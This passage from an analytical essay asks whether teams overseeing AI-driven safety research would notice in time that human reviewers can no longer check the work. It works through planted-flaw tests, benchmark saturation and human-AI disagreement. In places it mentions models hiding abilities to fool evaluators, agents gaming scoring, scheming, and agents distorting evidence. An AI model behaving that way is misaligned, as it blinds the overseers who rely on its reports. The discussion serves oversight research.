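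It would be more worrying if reviewers could not name any result that would have changed the verdict. The reviews don't fully show this problem, since METR named the outside evidence that changed its mind in May, and Anthropic raised its own rating in August after seeing how Mythos 5 behaved. But they come close, because in October METR doubted whether the methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result from such methods is weak evidence, like passing a planted-flaw test that is too easy, because they might well give the same result if the risk were high.

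Vague claims can cause the same problem even when the reviewers are excellent. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it.

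Before running their tests, companies could also write down which results would make them raise the risk rating and how likely those results would be if the model were dangerous. Reviewers could then dispute specific predictions. If reviewers with full access can't say what a dangerous model would have done differently in the tests, the problem is probably the tests or a lack of knowledge about such models, and replacing the reviewers would not fix it.

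## Whether the warning comes before or after the loss

A warning sign is useful only if somebody can still act on it. Lead time is the time between the sign and the loss it warns of, and it is negative if the sign appears afterwards. Response time is how long a team needs, once warned, to make its decisions safe again, for example by training reviewers, building better tests or accepting less work. A warning comes early enough only if:

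lead time > response time

A late warning still has some value because the team can recheck everything it has accepted since the last good test. This helps when the team can still reverse a decision, such as the choice of a training method for a small model. Rechecking can't undo harm that a misaligned model has already done after release.

### A worked example

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted flaws at the start, and their catch rate falls by 3 percentage points a month. The team considers reliable checking lost when the rate reaches 30%, which happens in month 10. Every three months, the team tests its reviewers on 50 newly planted flaws and compares the result with the first round.

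A round of 50 flaws can detect a fall of about 27 points in the catch rate four times out of five. The catch rate has fallen that far by month 9, so the first reliable warning comes one month before the loss. With luck, the team might get a significant result in month 6, four months before the loss.

Now suppose the catch rate falls twice as fast. Checking is lost in month 5, and only the month-3 round comes before that. That round has a slightly less than even chance of detecting the fall. The next round will almost certainly detect it, but a month too late.

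| Month | Catch rate, falling 3 points a month | Chance the round shows the fall | Catch rate, falling 6 points a month | Chance the round shows the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 15% | 42% | 45% |
| 6 | 42% | 45% | 24% (already lost) | 97% |
| 9 | 33% | 80% | 6% (already lost) | over 99% |

In general:

lead time = (fall that counts as a loss − fall the test can detect) / monthly fall − delay

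The delay is the wait for the next round of testing plus the time it takes to score it. At the original pace, the lead time is (30 − 27)/3 = 1 month, with no delay because a round falls in month 9. Doubling the pace reduces the 1 month to (30 − 27)/6 = 0.5 months, but the delay stays the same unless the team tests more often.

Larger rounds would give earlier warning. With about 117 flaws per round, the team could reliably detect a fall of 18 points. This would warn them four months before the loss at the original pace and two months before it at the faster one.

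The team could also test whether the whole 95% confidence interval for the catch rate in the latest round is still above 30%, instead of testing whether the rate has fallen. With 50 planted flaws, reviewers would have to catch at least 22 to pass. At the original pace, they would fail this test 56% of the time in month 6 and 93% of the time in month 9, compared with 45% and 80% for the test of a significant fall. Reviewers whose catch rate was still 60% would fail less than 1% of the time.

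The second test works better because it doesn't rely on an imprecise first round. But the team has to decide beforehand what catch rate is too low, and reviewers who start near 30%, like those in the medical trials, would usually fail on the first day.

### What a faster pace would mean

The faster case is worth planning for because AI development has recently sped up. METR estimated in November, based partly on benchmark scores, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an index that combines many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with the research.

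Scripps News reports two of METR's caveats. The acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look larger.

None of this measures how well people check research, and reviewers' catch rates need not fall twice as fast when models improve twice as fast. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of capability on oversight differed greatly between four games played by AI systems. The paper's model of that effect includes ranges where more capability makes no difference.

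METR's finding matters here mainly because well-informed people had underestimated the pace. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A team that tests its reviewers quarterly because it expects a slow decline could make the same mistake.

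If the acceleration is limited to well-specified tasks, reviewers may instead have less time for each result, even if no single result is harder to understand. Agents would produce high-scoring results faster, but people would need as long as before to judge what those results imply about a future model.

### How long a response takes

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows why training new reviewers can't protect the decisions a team makes before the training takes effect. Suppose a team needs 1 unit of checking ability, loses 10% of its ability each period, and waits four periods for new training to have any effect. If it starts with exactly 1 unit, its ability falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729, so it is below the requirement for three of the four decisions it makes before the training helps.

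To meet the requirement throughout, the team must start with more:

starting ability = required ability / *q*^(*L* − 1)

Here *q* is the share of ability that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before training takes effect. With *q* = 0.9 and *L* = 4, the team needs about 1.37 units, or 37% more than the minimum. The 10% loss per period and the four-period delay are hypothetical, but the same reasoning holds for any slow remedy. If the response takes longer than the lead time, the team needs spare ability before any warning arrives. Training already under way reduces the amount it needs.

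Other responses are faster, such as postponing a decision or telling reviewers to reject work on weaker suspicion. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that has just lost a very good automated checker detects 21.5% of errors if it tolerates false alarms on 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if it tolerates them on 20%. Accepting more false alarms would mean throwing out or delaying much more sound work, but the organisation could make the change the same day.

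Teams also lose time deciding whether a bad result is bad enough to act on. American nuclear regulators avoid that decision by setting a fixed threshold. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duty. Aviation shows what can happen without such a rule. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because automation was eroding their skills. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency was not well positioned to determine how often pilots did so.

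*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a fixed response for AI companies when staff don't understand their own work. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they didn't understand it well enough, the company would stop developing it and hold any release that depended on it until they did. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for overseeing frontier AI that makes people's understanding a condition for continuing.

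Such audits would make the response almost immediate and need no planted flaws, but they would miss some of the most important errors. Contributors would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably yet. People can also understand every step of a study and still accept a bad inference from it.

### Why there might be no warning

Mahran's partition theory, published in October 2026, gives a reason to think that review could fail without any visible change. The theory describes an evaluator by its partition, which divides all possible inputs into groups. Two inputs belong to the same group if they look identical to the evaluator, so it must give them the same verdict.

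Mahran illustrates this with a judge of worked solutions. Each solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. The judge looks only at the final answer, so it sorts them into ten groups, each containing a valid and a flawed solution with the same answer. It will pass a flawed solution with the right answer as readily as a valid one. More detailed instructions won't help if they still concern only the answer.

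If an evaluator can't make the distinctions its task requires, a pass from it looks exactly like a pass from an adequate evaluator. It can't discover the problem by examining itself, because its reports about its own abilities also depend on what it perceives. Harder test questions don't help either, because they demand more of the model under test without improving the evaluator's ability to tell answers apart.

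The theory makes strong assumptions. An evaluator has no memory of earlier inputs and always responds to the same input in the same way (any randomness counts as part of the input). It either can tell two inputs apart or it can't. Mahran acknowledges that real perception is noisy and a matter of degree, and that nobody has yet shown whether the results extend to that case.

Mahran developed the theory for testing AI models. Its main result is that a model hiding an ability can imitate a weaker model so well that the evaluator cannot tell the difference, if it can make every distinction the evaluator makes and knows how the evaluator perceives things. This result doesn't apply directly to a finished research paper, because the paper's contents don't change in response to a reviewer's questions. But reviewers still cannot give different verdicts to a sound study and a flawed one that look the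 same to them.

Human reviewers have advantages that the theory leaves out. They remember earlier studies, learn from colleagues and can run an experiment to reveal a difference they couldn't see by reading. Comparing two studies side by side counts as a new input in the theory, and may reveal a difference that neither study reveals alone. Reviewers also rarely catch all or none of the flaws of a given kind, so their catch rate may fall gradually, for example from 60% to 50% and then 40%, and a test can measure that decline.

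More importantly, the theory describes a limit on what reviewers' own verdicts can reveal, but a planted-flaw test adds someone who already knows where the flaw is. Mahran allows that an evaluator can learn of a blind spot from someone who doesn't share it. A warning is therefore possible for any kind of error that someone can recognise and plant. People would have to learn of other errors through events such as a failed replication or a model misbehaving after release.

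Review can also fail suddenly when it depends on a tool. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. Because human skill then adds little, the organisation stops giving its staff routine practice, and they detect only 21.5% of errors when the checker fails. An organisation with a weaker checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works, but its staff stay in practice and still detect 75.0% after it fails.

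These results come from a model, not observations, but doctors may have lost some skill in a similar way. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy at several hospitals. After the hospitals introduced AI assistance, the rate at which doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients might explain part of the fall.

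A team that tests its reviewers only with their usual AI tools would get no warning of such a loss. Testing the tool alone on recent work would also show whether new research has become too different for the tool to check.

The decline might also be sudden. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose benchmark scores rose far more than the earlier trend predicted. It cautions that the jump may be temporary if the model is just larger than its predecessors, and that Anthropic may have optimised more for its internal benchmarks. Nobody has shown that such a jump makes research suddenly harder to check. But if the reviewers' catch rate in the worked example fell by eight months' worth, or 24 points, in the two months after the month-3 round, it would drop from 51% to 27% before the next round.

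### What a team could see early

A warning may also come before the loss. Reviewers differ in skill and studies differ in difficulty, so people are unlikely to lose the ability to check everything at once. They should first miss the subtler flaws in the most difficult work, while still catching most others. This is only an expectation, because Shenoy and colleagues tested auditors of AI safety research at one point in time, and a single test can't show a trend.

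A team can get a warning before any decline begins by testing reviewers on harder work. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the flaws in today's work, and 35% in studies chosen to resemble what the next generation of agents might produce. If checking counts as lost at 30%, the team knows after a single round, without waiting for a significant fall, that checking will be close to lost once ordinary work becomes that hard. The result doesn't show when that will happen, and the testers have to guess what future agents' research will look like, though an early version of a new model could supply some realistic examples.

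Testers can also use weaker reviewers to study now how human checking fails. They could give the same flawed studies to specialists with two hours, specialists with 20 minutes and researchers from a neighbouring field. They would record how many flaws each group catches, which kinds it misses, how confident its members are and how often they disagree with an AI reviewer. If the weaker groups still catch coding errors but stop noticing bad inferences, the testers know what to look for when their specialists begin to fail. If those groups also remain just as confident, the testers learn that they can't rely on reviewers to say when a study is too hard for them to check.

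Non-experts could stand in for future experts in an experiment. Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance would let average crowd workers evaluate new string theory research. Having non-experts review research that specialists can check would show how reviewers behave when the work is far beyond them. But specialists might fail differently, particularly if training has made agents' errors convincing to experts.

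Hurried reviewers are probably the most realistic model of the near future. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They cite Anthropic's figure that by August Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can approve work without understanding it. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

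A shortage of time is easier to see coming than a shortage of ability. A team can compare the hours of review its studies need with the hours they get, without planting any flaws. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI research has been automated, likewise distinguishes the oversight the work needs from the oversight it gets. Bodkin and colleagues looked at leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Fewer comments could mean better code, so the fall is not proof of worse review. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests checking how often reviewers escalate a problem and whether they can change the outcome, since they may otherwise end up only confirming decisions while still appearing to be in control.

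A shortage of reviewer time is also easier to fix than work that has become too hard to check. If reviewers fail because they have 20 minutes for work that needs two hours, the team can submit fewer studies, and the catch rate should recover as soon as reviewers catch up. So the lead time is likely to be longer, and the response time shorter, when the cause is volume.

### Checking the agent as well as the work

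If people begin to lose the ability to check the research, they can still study the agent that produced it. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, in which people judge a piece of work, possibly with AI help, from process-focused evaluation, in which they examine the agent and how developers made it. In practice, most evaluation mixes the two.

Researchers could study how an agent's behaviour changes between tasks that people check well and tasks they check poorly. They could train it on easily checked tasks and test it on harder ones whose answers they have withheld. If its work gets worse as checking gets weaker, they have a warning that doesn't depend on reviewers spotting the errors unaided. Carlsmith thinks such experiments could be extremely powerful even without much insight into the model's internal states, provided that the agent isn't deliberately distorting the evidence.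 Researchers would still have to extrapolate from the results, because nobody has answers to the tasks that matter most.

Carlsmith also expects the easier part of alignment research to help with the harder part. AI agents could run many experiments on evaluation methods, and people could check those experiments in the ordinary scientific way. If this worked, checking would improve as the research became more difficult, and the loss of reliable human checking would come later or not at all. Other fields will face similar problems with evaluating AI research, so many people will have a reason to solve them. Carlsmith worries that the solutions may arrive too late, after AI has begun to speed up its own development.

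Another way to gain time is to limit how capable the agents are. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers people handing over nearly all safety work and strategic decisions to AI systems. If this has to happen, Greenblatt thinks the safest choice is systems only a little more capable than the job requires. Less capable systems are easier to oversee on a given task and less likely to be scheming. At first, Greenblatt would use systems whose quality of thought is no better than that of top human experts.

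This would help with timing because the agents' work would stop getting harder to judge, at least for a while. It would not solve the problem of how much work there is to check, since Greenblatt notes that AI systems as capable as top experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people. A team would also need to know the minimum capability, but Greenblatt admits that nobody knows exactly which skills the job requires.

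Greenblatt also doesn't expect people to keep checking everything. The proposal is for a situation in which they already have to rely on AI systems for work they can't check effectively, possibly in a rush. Greenblatt considers a rushed handover very dangerous and would much prefer more time. People could hand over some tasks and keep others, such as strategic choices. For a team that still relies on human review, this suggests handing over each kind of task separately, based on how well its reviewers catch flaws planted in that kind of work.

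### Which signal is likely to come first

Saturated evaluations will probably give the earliest warning of the three signals. A computer can score thousands of questions whenever a team trains a new model, so the team can see within days that scores are near the maximum, or that the gap between research scores and independent scores is growing. This can happen while people can still examine the work and find what the test missed, as Anthropic's researchers did when their agents gamed the scoring. But many tests saturate without people losing the ability to judge the work, so this signal will produce many false alarms.

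Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed of its research, but was less confident of this than before because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. In November, METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. The saturated tests had therefore given a reason for doubt about three months before METR's estimate. But the faster progress in METR's data had begun in October 2025, so Anthropic acknowledged the doubt well after progress sped up.

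Planted-flaw tests give less notice than saturated benchmarks do, because each round is expensive and small rounds detect only large falls in the catch rate. But they measure human checking directly, so a clear fall is much better evidence of a coming loss than a saturated benchmark is.

Disagreement between human and AI judgments will probably give the least notice. The overall rate of disagreement is too ambiguous to serve as a warning by itself. By the time disputes that nobody can settle are common, people have already lost much of their ability to judge the work, so the warning comes at about the same time as the loss or after it.

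One version of the disagreement signal could come earlier. As AI reviewers improve, people may at first be right in most disputes, then be wrong more often but recognise their mistakes on a second look, and only later become unable to tell who is right. The physicists in *TheoPhysEval*, who found their own errors on rechecking, were at the middle stage. A team that tracks how often its human reviewers turn out to be wrong in settled disputes might notice a change while people can still settle them. If the team's AI reviewer learned from independently verified answers, and a slower check could settle disputes with little effort, disagreement could rank above planted flaws and perhaps above saturation.

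Planted flaws could give the earliest warning if a team used large, frequent rounds and included harder flaws, hurried reviewers and reviewers without their tools. Such a test could expose a weakness before ordinary review got worse. Planted flaws would also give the earliest warning where research has no numerical score to saturate, as is the case for much of the fuzzy work that a safety assessment depends on. Saturation would give the latest warning if agents found shortcuts that raised the research score and the independent score together, because the gap between them would stay small.

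If the loss is sudden, all three signals may come after it. Only measures already in place would then protect a team, such as spare reviewing ability, a limit on how much work it accepts, or a rule that blocks a release unless reviewers have recently passed a test.
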